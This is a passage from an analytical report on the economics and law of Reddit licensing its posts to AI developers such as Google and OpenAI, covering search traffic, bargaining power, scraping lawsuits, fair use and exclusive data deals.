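Wong said in an interview after the results that Reddit was still talking to its partners. Executives wanted chatbots to show when an answer was based on Reddit and to direct people to the site, The Straits Times reported.

### Why Google has the stronger hand

Google disputes that its AI answers deprive other sites of visitors. A spokesman said its AI search features "send billions of clicks to the web every week", according to PPC Land. When the education company Chegg sued Google in 2025 over lost revenue, Google said AI Overviews sent traffic to a wider range of sites, according to International Business Times. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has argued that Google needs a thriving web because search would be useless without one.

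A total in the billions doesn't show whether websites get more or fewer clicks than they would without the summaries, or how many of the clicks go to Reddit. In independent research mentioned by The Next Web, people clicked through a third to a half less often when an AI Overview appeared. Huffman said in July that AI Overviews had yet to benefit Reddit as much as ordinary links had. By October he was saying that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, "does not drive traffic", according to *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026).

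AI summaries aren't the only cause of Reddit's losses, though. Huffman told investors that some of the volatility abroad came from declining traffic to Reddit's machine-translated pages. News sites have also fared very differently under the same search engine. According to figures that the *Journal* corrected a day after publication, search traffic fell 44% at the *Washington Post* and 3% at *People*, but rose 15% at the BBC and 16% at the *Guardian*.

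A website can tell Google not to train AI models on its pages, but it has had no simple way to keep them out of Google's AI answers. Google uses the same crawl for those answers and for ordinary search results, so a site that wants to appear in search has generally had to allow the AI answers too. This leaves Reddit with poor alternatives to renewing its deal with Google.

Reddit could let the licence expire and leave its public pages open. Google would lose the live feed and the extra signals, but by its own reading of the law it could keep summarising threads. Reddit would give up $60 million a year and win back few visitors, if any.

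Reddit could instead block Google's crawler entirely. This would hurt Google, which would lose a source that many people look for by name. But it would also put up to $585 million of Reddit's advertising revenue at risk, nearly ten times the fee, so Google has good reason to doubt that Reddit would do it.

If Reddit's realistic alternative is to let the licence expire, $L$ is small, because most of the harm from AI answers would happen anyway. $V$ is also smaller than Google's reliance on Reddit would suggest, because Google would keep much of the content. Both lower the fee. This is why a platform that needs search visitors has little bargaining power with the company that runs search, even if that company's answers depend heavily on the platform's posts.

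Reddit has been much firmer with smaller search engines. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reports that in 2024, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek stopped returning full Reddit results while Google kept them. Losing visitors from those companies presumably hurt Reddit far less than losing Google's would have.

Google also decides how prominently Reddit appears in its search results. Glenn Gabe, the search consultant who estimated OpenAI's fee at $70 million, noted that Reddit's drop in the rankings coincided with the renewal talks. The timing isn't evidence that Google used rankings to pressure Reddit. Google had released a general update in May and a spam update in June, and the loss of translated pages may explain part of the drop. But Wong said that many changes in search "are not visible to us", so Reddit has to negotiate without knowing why its traffic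 is changing.

Regulation may improve Reddit's bargaining position. Britain's competition authority has ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI features without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google said in June 2026 that it would comply and would test the controls in the United Kingdom before offering them worldwide, but it gave no date for the wider release. It had earlier called a separate opt-out a substantial engineering challenge, but it may also have had commercial reasons not to offer one. Internal documents show that Google had discussed giving publishers more control and dropped the idea as AI search was becoming a source of revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Keyword's *AI search reshapes how publishers think about traffic*.

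If the controls work as ordered, Reddit could withhold its threads from AI Overviews and keep its links. Google would then have to pay for something it now gets from an ordinary crawl, so $V$ would rise. Some of the lost visits would then also count in $L$, because Reddit could prevent them by withholding its threads.

Reddit might still lose some visits if it refuses. PPC Land describes research on news publishers that used robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect from a website, to block AI companies' crawlers. Visits to their sites fell by about 23%, or 14% in data that counted only human browsing. Another study found an average loss of about 7% and attributed it mainly to the publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers. Reddit's losses could well be smaller than these news sites' because many people already look for it by name. However, the publishers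 did not block Google's search crawler, which would be a more drastic step.

### A mainly logged-in Reddit

On 29 October 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a primarily logged-in site. It planned to begin tests outside the United States before the end of the year and then make broader changes gradually. Logged-out visitors will still see the homepage and any page they reach through a link from a search engine or a friend. Fischer reported that Reddit hadn't decided what else to leave open.

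Huffman said he had resisted the change because he believed in the open internet. The reasons he gave for it now were a better experience for users, more effective advertising and protection from bots that scrape the site (collect its content automatically). According to the company, most unauthorised scraping takes place on pages that anyone can read without an account.

The change could pay for itself even if many visitors leave. If a logged-in user is worth five times as much as another visitor, Reddit only needs to convert one in five of the people it now lets in without an account to make up for losing the other four. This calculation is optimistic, since people who sign up only to get past a barrier will probably use the site less than existing members. Huffman said the company would watch the conversion rate as one measure of success.

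The plan should also help Reddit in negotiations. With fewer threads open to everyone, developers can collect less without paying, so a licence becomes more valuable to them. And a platform with more direct users has less to lose from a dispute with a search engine.

The effect will probably be weaker on Google than on other developers. If people can still open a Reddit page from Google's results, Google's crawler presumably still needs to read that page, and may be able to summarise it. The change is also gradual and starts with tests abroad, so it can't do much to reduce Reddit's dependence on search before early 2027, when the analyst expected the renewals. It may matter more for the contracts after these.

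Reddit said that it would go on licensing its content and would rely on those agreements to set fair terms for scraping and use.

### Alternatives to a flat fee

A flat fee is simple to administer, and each side knows in advance what it will pay or receive. But the fee can soon stop matching how much the data is used. If Reddit supported 10 billion AI answers in a year, a flat fee of $60 million would come to 0.6 cents per answer. If the number of answers doubled, the flat fee would fall to 0.3 cents per answer, while **payment per use** at the original rate would bring Reddit $120 million. Payment per use would also roughly track Reddit's losses, because each answer may replace a visit to the site.

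Payment per use is hard to check, however. Only the developer sees all its model's answers, so the platform needs reliable reports or a right to audit them. An answer may draw on ten pages, and the contract has to specify how to divide the credit. The developer could also cut its bill by citing cheaper sources. Payment per use suits grounding much better than training, because nobody can reliably tell which of a model's answers were influenced by a particular comment in its training data.

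**Payment per crawl** avoids some of this by charging when software collects a page. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, began testing such a system in 2025. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, the website can respond with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. The website can count these requests itself, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's records.

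But the number of crawls has little to do with how much value the developer gets. The developer might crawl the dishwasher thread once, pay a cent, and use it in a million answers. A fast-moving thread that nobody asks about could cost more, because the crawler has to keep returning for new comments.

In July 2026, Cloudflare shifted from charging per crawl towards payments that depend on whether content contributed to an answer, PPC Land reported. The change suggests that charging per crawl hadn't worked well enough, although it doesn't show how many developers paid or how much. Cloudflare also decided that from 15 September, for new websites joining its network, it would by default block crawlers used for training or by AI agents on pages with advertisements, while still allowing search crawlers. Developers have little reason to pay for pages they can take freely, so blocking gives them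 some reason to pay, but the exception for search leaves the problem with Google largely unchanged.

**Really Simple Licensing** (RSL) is a shared format for stating licence terms, not a method of payment. It launched in September 2025 with support from several large websites, including Reddit. A website links from its robots.txt file to a machine-readable licence, which might allow free use with credit to the source, or require a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer. An associated body, the RSL Collective, aims to negotiate and collect payments for many websites together, much as music-rights societies do for songwriters.

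This could help small forums, which can't afford to negotiate with every developer and have little bargaining power on their own. But a crawler can ignore the terms unless the website also blocks it or is willing to sue. The number of websites that publish RSL terms is a poor measure of take-up, because a website can post a price without finding a buyer.

The larger payments still seem to come from direct agreements. Google pays more than 200 publishers for access to their content for AI use, according to PPC Land. Reddit supported RSL from the start but has continued to negotiate privately with Google and OpenAI. In those talks it can ask for visitors, attribution and control over how its posts appear, as well as money.

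## Taking conversations without paying: scraping and the courts

A developer that doesn't want to pay Reddit can collect public threads without a licence, and Reddit says several companies have done so. Lawsuits over scraping affect the price of a licence even for developers that never go to court, because much of a licence's value is protection from such a lawsuit.

### How legal risk limits the fee

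In the bargaining model, a developer pays at most $V$, its gain from a licence compared with its best alternative. If that alternative is scraping, then

$$V = B + C + pD$$

$B$ is the value of what scraping can't provide, such as the live feed and extra signals. $C$ is what the developer saves by not collecting the pages itself or paying lawyers to defend the scraping. $p$ is the chance in a given year that the developer loses in court or settles, and $D$ is what that would cost, including damages and any work to remove the data from its products.

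Suppose $B$ and $C$ are each $10 million a year and $D$ is $200 million. Suppose also that the licence costs the platform nothing and that the two sides split the gain equally.

| Chance of losing in a given year ($p$) | Most the developer will pay ($V$) | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20m | $10m |
| 10% | $40m | $20m |
| 25% | $70m | $35m |
| 50% | $120m | $60m |

The numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the price can depend on how developers expect judges to rule. A developer also won't pay more than the data is worth to it, however great the legal risk, because it can do without the data.

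$D$ depends on how a court measures the harm. If a developer that loses only has to pay the fee it avoided, the threat of a lawsuit is weak. With a fee of $60 million and an even chance of losing, the expected damages are $30 million, so scraping is cheaper unless $B$ and $C$ add at least another $30 million. To get the full fee, a platform needs a claim with heavier penalties or a court order that stops the developer from using the data.

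### Claims open to a platform that doesn't own the posts

A company with only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts generally can't sue others for copying them, so platforms rely on other grounds.

To win a claim for breach of contract, a platform has to show that the developer agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement is hard to prove when anyone can read a page without clicking to accept the terms, because the developer can deny that it agreed. That denial is less convincing once the platform has told the developer in writing to stop.

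A claim of unjust enrichment doesn't require an agreement. The platform argues that the developer gained at its expense and that it would be unfair to let the developer keep the gain. But the gain comes from copying text, so this claim looks a lot like a copyright claim by a company that doesn't own the copyright.

Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case servers. The platform usually has to show that the crawler did some harm, for example by slowing the site down. CJR reported that Reddit accuses the AI company Anthropic of making more than 100,000 unauthorised visits after Anthropic said it had stopped. Apollo, the reading app that closed in 2023, made 7 billion requests in a month, about 70,000 times as many. If Anthropic's alleged visits were Reddit's only evidence, Reddit would struggle to show that they burdened its servers.

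The legal ground with the clearest penalties is the anti-circumvention rule in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to copyrighted work. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove how much it lost. For 100,000 acts, that would be $20 million to $250 million, although the parties would surely argue about what counts as one act.

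The rule doesn't help a platform that only asks crawlers to stay away. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in a case against OpenAI that ignoring a robots.txt file does not violate the rule. Sookman (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

### When copyright law overrides a platform's terms

Federal copyright law can also override, or preempt, claims based on state law, including contract, unjust enrichment and trespass. It does so if the material is the kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to copyright. A claim survives this test if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, such as a broken promise about how to use a website. Even then, a court can find the claim preempted because it conflicts with the aims of copyright law.

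X lost on the second of these theories in 2024, when Judge Alsup dismissed its complaint against Bright Data over the collection and sale of public posts. He held that X was trying to control the copying of posts that its users owned, which would give it a private version of copyright without the limits Congress had set. He also warned against letting platforms decide who may collect information that they have made public but don't own.

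The usual reply is that copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who agree to it. That difference matters for a small forum, but less for a platform that can require agreement from anyone who wants to read what hundreds of millions of people have written.

The order dealt with the complaint X had filed at that point, and it doesn't bind other judges. It left room for claims based more on damage to a platform's computers than on copying.

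### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a San Francisco court in June 2025. According to PPC Land, Reddit alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on Reddit posts since December 2021, including posts from forums for simple explanations and creative writing. Anthropic disagreed with the claims and said it would defend itself "vigorously", according to Fortune (2025).

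Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists the complaint's five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition. In the interference claim, Reddit argues that Anthropic disrupted Reddit's agreements with its users by ignoring their privacy choices. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, Reddit also says that unlicensed use harms a market it has established, in which licences limit what buyers may do with posts.

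Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram gave a plausible reason for Reddit's choice of claims. He said copyright claims are harder to prove and that state law gives Reddit more ways to protect its data.

In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court. She agreed that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but found that none of the five claims asserts rights equivalent to copyright. The claims concern how and why Anthropic accessed the site, the burden on Reddit's servers, promises to users and alleged misrepresentations. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer agreed at the hearing that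 Reddit's user agreement allows bots to access the site but not to scrape it.

The order decided only which court would hear the case. Judge Thompson wrote that the user agreement binds both companies, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain".

Reddit's motion to return the case to state court had relied on the same distinction between complete preemption, which can move a lawsuit to federal court, and ordinary preemption, which is a defence (Reddit, 2026). Anthropic could therefore raise preemption again in state court, and it did so in June. It argued that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" copyright, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). The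 argument about conflict resembles Judge Alsup's reasoning in the X case, and Judge Thompson's ruling on equivalent rights doesn't necessarily resolve it.

The two companies argued the point before Judge Harold Kahn for nearly two hours on 12 August (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule (Miller, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, 2026). In late September, Anthropic still hadn't had to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits.

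A Reddit victory on preemption would matter beyond this case. Fair use, the main defence AI companies have used against authors, applies to copyright claims but not to contract claims. If the contract claim survives, Anthropic could lose even if it is right that copyright law permits training. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that developers trained many other models on scraped text, so other website owners may bring similar claims.

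### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, along with SerpApi and two other companies, in federal court in New York. This time the alleged scraping took place on Google's results pages, which show snippets of Reddit posts. Reddit says SerpApi supplied a tool for collecting those pages and Perplexity used the snippets to ground its answers. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

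Reddit can't easily enforce its own terms on someone else's website, so it relied mainly on the DMCA. Its DMCA claim concerns SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated software out of its search results.

Perplexity replied that the law doesn't make a company liable for buying scraped data, and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, said in a press release that Reddit's users had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith", and objected to Reddit trying to make money from their posts (SerpApi, 2026).

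At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims go ahead, for reasons summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He found that SearchGuard can count as an access control even though people can read the same snippets freely, and compared it to a door that opens only for residents whose faces it recognises. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had run the searches itself, which would weaken its defence that it only bought data.

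Ownership was less of an obstacle than it would have been in a copyright case, because the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, and Judge Engelmayer held that this isn't limited to copyright owners. Reddit also wrote tens of thousands of the site's posts and comments itself. The judge accepted lost licence income as a plausible injury because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence, which is an example of the bargaining model's point about $V$.

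Reddit's existing licences helped it too. A judge in California dismissed a similar claim by Google against SerpApi because Google hadn't given enough detail about its licences for the content in its search results. Reddit, by contrast, described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google and a duty to protect posts from unauthorised access. So a licence can make the data more expensive for companies that didn't sign it, by giving the platform better grounds to sue them.

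But Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, ruling that they were in substance copyright claims. Four months earlier, Judge Thompson had found the same two kinds of claim different enough from copyright to return them to a state court. The facts may explain part of the difference, since Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaking the rules of Reddit's own site. Still, a developer trying to estimate $p$ can't assume that one court will follow the other.

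He also rejected a claim under another part of the DMCA, which covers tools for defeating limits on copying. He reasoned that SearchGuard controls who can access the text, not what they do with it afterwards.

Like Judge Thompson, Judge Engelmayer had to work from Reddit's allegations. The ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity or the scraping companies broke the law, as Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* points out.

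Some critics don't want Reddit to win. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick counted disputes over training data among attempts to put up toll booths on the open web. His concern is reasonable, because a rule that lets a page be open to people but legally closed to software could cover a researcher's or archivist's software as well as an AI company's. However, Judge Engelmayer gave weight to users' interest in being able to delete their posts. Reddit lets people delete what they have written about addiction, trauma or their relationships, but a scraped copy can outlast the deletion.

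### What a fair-use ruling would change

Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. As of early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Anthropic told potential investors much the same in October, as noted in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

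The rulings so far partly favor developers. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had to stand trial for downloading pirated copies, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, equal to 25 years of Google's reported payments to Reddit, and a judge has given the settlement final approval, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. A settlement over whole pirated books is a poor guide to what a court would award for public comments, but the case shows that a developer can be allowed to train on a text and still pay heavily for how it got it.

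Meta won a separate case over books in the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case. A federal appeals court has since ruled against a legal research startup for using content from Westlaw, a legal database. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

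The next big decision is likely to come from Judge Stein, who is hearing the combined lawsuits of the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. By 6 November he had approved 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers say the case covers 10.8 million works, and OpenAI has quoted outside briefs in its favour, including the US government's (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

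If OpenAI wins, news and book publishers will lose much of their power to charge for training. Reddit has less to lose directly, because it was never in a strong position to sue for copyright infringement. Its users could sue, but US law generally requires people to register a copyright first, and hardly anyone registers their comments.

There could still be an indirect effect, because a judge who believes that Congress meant to permit training may be more reluctant to let a website's terms forbid it. That would strengthen Anthropic's argument about conflict with copyright law. A ruling limited to training would also leave the legality of grounding unsettled, and developers need Reddit's new posts most for grounding.

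### Europe's right to opt out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but lets rights owners opt out (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*). If an owner opts out properly, a developer can't rely on this exception and needs a licence or some other legal basis to copy the material. An owner's refusal has less effect in the United States, where it doesn't decide whether copying is fair use.

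The right to opt out should raise the price of a news archive, since a publisher can opt out for everything it owns. It is less useful to a forum, because only the rights owner can opt out and most posts belong to users. Reddit can publish a refusal that covers its whole site, but a developer might dispute whether a company with a non-exclusive licence can opt out on its users' behalf. It isn't realistic to expect millions of users to opt out individually.

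European rules also require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Jurcys and Fenwick say this should lead to more licensing, because owners who know a developer used their work can demand a deal. In the formula, disclosure raises $p$ by making secret use harder. Jurcys and Fenwick also report criticism that the opt-out does little for individual owners, who are the people writing on forums.

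### What a login wall changes

Reddit's plan to put more of its site behind a login would remove one of the main weaknesses in its contract claim. People must accept the user agreement to create an account, so a developer that collected posts through an account would find it hard to argue that it had never agreed to the terms.

A login should also make a DMCA claim simpler. Judge Engelmayer had to explain how SearchGuard could control access to snippets that anyone can read, whereas content behind a login is visible only to people with an account. A developer could still argue, for example, that it used a valid account and so didn't bypass anything, which would shift the dispute back towards the contract.

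Users would own their posts even behind a login, so a developer could still argue that copyright law overrides a platform's terms against copying. Judge Alsup dismissed X's complaint in 2024, even though X had put most of its content behind a login by July 2023.

Threads that visitors can still open from a search engine or shared link would raise the same questions about agreement as they do now. Reddit has tried to close other routes to its threads. According to CJR, in August 2025 it restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, to stop AI companies from scraping old threads there.

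Neither step affects the copies that developers already have. A login wall should therefore raise the price of new posts more than that of the old archive. A developer that trained on Reddit's threads years ago may face legal risk for doing so, but it doesn't need to get past a login to reuse them.

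## Exclusive access and platforms that belong to AI developers

A platform that can block unlicensed companies from its new posts could sell exclusive access to a single developer. Reddit doesn't seem to have done this, although early press reports said it had. X, YouTube, Facebook and LinkedIn belong to companies that build AI models, which have less reason to sell access to anyone else.

### When an exclusive deal pays

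A platform can sell the same data to many buyers, so signing an exclusive contract means giving up every other buyer's fee. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI probably pays about $55 million. To have OpenAI cut off, Google would have to pay Reddit at least $115 million a year, plus about $6 million to replace the smaller licensees' fees.

Even that might not be enough, because OpenAI could raise its own offer. If the licence is worth $110 million a year to OpenAI, it would pay up to that amount to keep its access, and the price of exclusivity would rise to at least $170 million. Let $V_O$ be the value of a licence to OpenAI, $L_O$ Reddit's loss from supplying OpenAI, and $E$ the extra profit Google would make if OpenAI had no access. Leaving out the smaller licensees, exclusivity pays only if

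$$E > V_O - L_O$$

If supplying OpenAI costs Reddit nothing, Google would have to gain more than $110 million a year just from OpenAI's absence.

Google could find it worthwhile to pay Reddit for exclusive access if it competes with OpenAI for the same people. Suppose Reddit's threads would bring OpenAI $110 million of extra profit, all from people who would otherwise have used Google. Google would lose roughly that much, and might also have to spend more to keep its remaining users, so shutting OpenAI out could be worth the price. If half of OpenAI's gain came from people who would never have used Google, Google would lose only about $55 million, and an exclusive contract would cost more than it was worth.

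Each additional buyer makes exclusivity more expensive. Exclusivity is also worth less if the companies it shuts out can scrape the same threads.

Reddit's decision to sell to both companies suggests that neither offered enough to make up for losing the other. The data may still matter a lot to both. Google may have seen no point in paying to exclude a rival that already had old threads and might be able to scrape new ones. The US government was also suing Google over exclusive contracts when it signed with Reddit, which gave it a legal reason for caution. Even a non-exclusive licence may cost more than most companies can pay.

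Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to evidence in the government's case. That is about $72 million a day, more than it reportedly pays Reddit for data in a year.

### The case for sharing data widely

Two developers that each hold a million threads can pool them and train on two million each. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that because data can be shared in this way, society may gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. But firms that own data may hoard it because they fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers the rights to their data can come close to the best outcome, since consumers would weigh their privacy against the money from selling to many firms.

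In a column for general readers, Jones and Tonetti use the example of Tesla, which collects driving data from its customers' cars. If drivers could sell that data to several carmakers, they argue, cars would become safer sooner. Tesla would charge more for its cars, but drivers could recover some of the difference by selling their data.

Reddit's users already have something like these rights, since they could legally sell the same comments to another developer. But one person's comments are worth too little to justify a contract, so an organisation would have to sell on behalf of a great many users and find a way to get their posts out of Reddit's archive.

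The CGO, a research center at Utah State University, objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that data can lose value for several reasons, including ageing, deliberate poisoning, and test questions leaking into training data. They add that a dataset is worth less to each buyer as more companies get access to it. Users gain part of what those buyers lose, because if two chatbots can both answer a question about a broken dishwasher, neither can charge much for the answer.

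The argument for exclusivity is stronger for data that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a developer pays doctors $10 million to write and correct medical conversations. If its rivals could use the result for free, each developer would do better to wait for another to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas use the term "commissioning" for paying people to create data. They report that Mercor, a company that finds experts to produce such data, had annual revenue of about $450 million.

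The case for exclusive licensing is weaker for forum posts, because users had already written them for free on a site funded by advertising. More licensing income might lead Reddit to spend more on blocking spam and bots, but several non-exclusive buyers can provide that income just as well as one exclusive buyer.

### What is known about exclusivity in Reddit's contracts

Google bought Reddit's first big licence, news of which broke in February 2024. Social Media Today wrote at the time that one AI company would get Reddit's insights "exclusively to itself" and guessed that the company was OpenAI. That claim was doubtful even before OpenAI signed too, because Reddit had already disclosed several licences, as Fortune reported.

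Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Google's contract as non-exclusive. They mark only three of their 24 deals as exclusive. Two of those are investments in companies: Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, which labels training data, and Salesforce's purchase of Informatica, which makes data management software. The third is OpenAI's licence with News Corp. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say exclusivity earns a higher price, but they give no non-exclusive price for the same archive, so it is hard to tell how much higher.

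A contract can also favour one buyer without being exclusive. In a **most-favoured-buyer clause**, the seller promises a customer that nobody else will get better terms. Suppose Reddit had made Google such a promise about its total fee, and a startup offered Reddit $5 million a year for the same access. If Reddit accepted, it would have to cut Google's fee from $60 million to $5 million, so it would refuse, even though supplying the startup would cost it almost nothing. Such clauses often apply only to comparable buyers, which would allow a discount for a small company.

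A **field-of-use clause** limits what a buyer may do with the data. A platform could let one developer use its posts in a search engine and another use them only for training. It could also give one buyer the exclusive right to display posts in a particular way, or deliver new posts to that buyer an hour before anyone else.

Reddit and its buyers have not published their contracts, and no public report describes a most-favoured-buyer clause in them. The announcements describe broad permitted uses but don't make clear whether either developer has a right the other lacks.

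Payment in services can also tie a platform to a buyer. News Corp receives credits for OpenAI's software along with cash. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that switching becomes more expensive once a seller has built such software into its products. Reddit uses AI services from both Google and OpenAI, which probably makes it less dependent on either.

### The search engines that lost Reddit

Reddit updated its robots.txt file to keep out crawlers it hadn't approved, and the change took effect on 1 July 2024. As a result, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek lost access to new Reddit threads, while Google kept its access. Qwant, a search engine popular in France, also seemed to be affected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit blocks Bing, several other search engines from indexing its platform* (2024). Reddit confirmed the restrictions on 25 July.

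The block had a few exceptions. Brave's search engine still worked, according to Engadget's *AI search engines that don’t pay up can’t index Reddit content*. According to Laptop Mag's *Reddit just disappeared from most search engines*, the block affected search engines that don't rely on Google's index, so a service that bought its results from Google could presumably still show Reddit threads.

A Reddit spokesman told The Verge that the block was "not at all related" to the Google partnership, according to an excerpt of the article on downes.ca. Reddit told Engadget that the other search engines hadn't agreed to its requirements on AI training, and that it was in talks with several of them. According to Laptop Mag, a Reddit administrator also complained that more commercial scrapers were claiming that the site's terms didn't bind them.

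Reddit's explanation is plausible, since a company with both a search engine and a chatbot can use one crawl for both. But Google had met Reddit's requirements through a contract under which it also pays Reddit, so the requirements were hard to separate from payment in practice. It isn't clear whether a small search engine could have regained access for free by promising not to train on the posts. Critics quoted by Search Engine Roundtable worried that the block would increase Google's monopoly power, whatever Reddit's reasons.

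Economists call it foreclosure when a company weakens its rivals by denying them an input they need or raising the input's cost. Reddit doesn't run a general search engine, so it had little to gain directly from weakening Bing. Google did have something to gain, but no public evidence shows that it asked Reddit to block anyone. The harm to competition also depends on how many people would switch search engines over one missing site. Some probably would, given how many add "reddit" to their searches.

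These questions are now part of Reddit's litigation over scraping. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, describes counterclaims under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. According to the counterclaims, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to Reddit six months before Google introduced SearchGuard to protect its results pages. After that, a company without a licence could not easily collect Reddit's threads from either Reddit or Google.

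The counterclaims seek triple damages, which US antitrust law allows. But they are still unproven, and the law generally lets a company choose its customers. The case would be much stronger if Reddit's contract turned out to limit its freedom to supply Google's rivals.

### Developers that own platforms

An AI developer that owns a platform doesn't have to negotiate for its posts or worry about renewing a license. It can also use information that a licensee might never get, such as how long people spent reading a reply, and it can refuse to supply data to its competitors.

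The clearest example is X, which Musk's AI company, xAI, bought in March 2025. That June, X changed its developer terms to forbid using its posts or API to train foundation or frontier models, so paying for an API plan doesn't include permission for that kind of training. X could still allow it in a private contract, but no such contract is public.

X has also tried to charge for scraping. Under terms that took effect in November 2024, anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day owes the company $15,000 per million, or 1.5 cents per post. Google pays Reddit about the same for each new item. X might struggle to collect the money, given its earlier loss against Bright Data.

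An independent X could sell its data to any developer that offered more than the cost of supplying it. Its present owner, xAI, also has to consider the effect on its chatbot, Grok. If a rival offered $50 million a year for X's posts but would use them to take $80 million of profit from Grok, xAI would do better to refuse. This is the hoarding that Jones and Tonetti describe. The motive existed before xAI bought X, because Musk already controlled both companies.

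The next table shows the published policies of four platform owners as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Platform | Owner | What the owner trains on | What other developers may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | xAI | Public posts, unless the user opts out | No training of foundation or frontier models |
| YouTube | Google | Some uploaded videos | No training unless the video's creator allows it |
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta | Adults' public posts and comments | No automated collection without permission |
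| LinkedIn | Microsoft | Profiles and public posts, unless the user opts out | No automated collection without permission |

YouTube hosts conversations in interviews, podcasts and comments. Since December 2024, its creators have been able to let selected outside companies train on their videos, but the setting is off by default. To train on the videos itself, Google needs only the licence that creators grant when they upload them.

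A ban doesn't always stop rivals from using a platform's data. In 2024, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of continuous speech contains 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the estimated size of Reddit's archive, but it is spoken language, which Reddit doesn't have.

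An AI developer can own a large platform and still lack the kinds of conversation it needs. Social Media Today noted that Meta has claimed an advantage from the material people publish on Facebook and Instagram. But much of that material is pictures and videos, and Meta says it doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. LinkedIn's posts are mostly about work, so they are a poor substitute for Reddit's advice on illness or broken appliances.

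Several Chinese developers own platforms too. Tencent has WeChat, which combines messaging with public articles. ByteDance has the video app Douyin, and Baidu has Tieba, a set of forums similar to subreddits. Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, can draw on articles published in WeChat, which outside search engines have only limited access to. This gives Tencent an advantage in grounding its chatbot's answers, even if it never trains on private messages. It isn't clear how much of their users' conversations these companies use for training.

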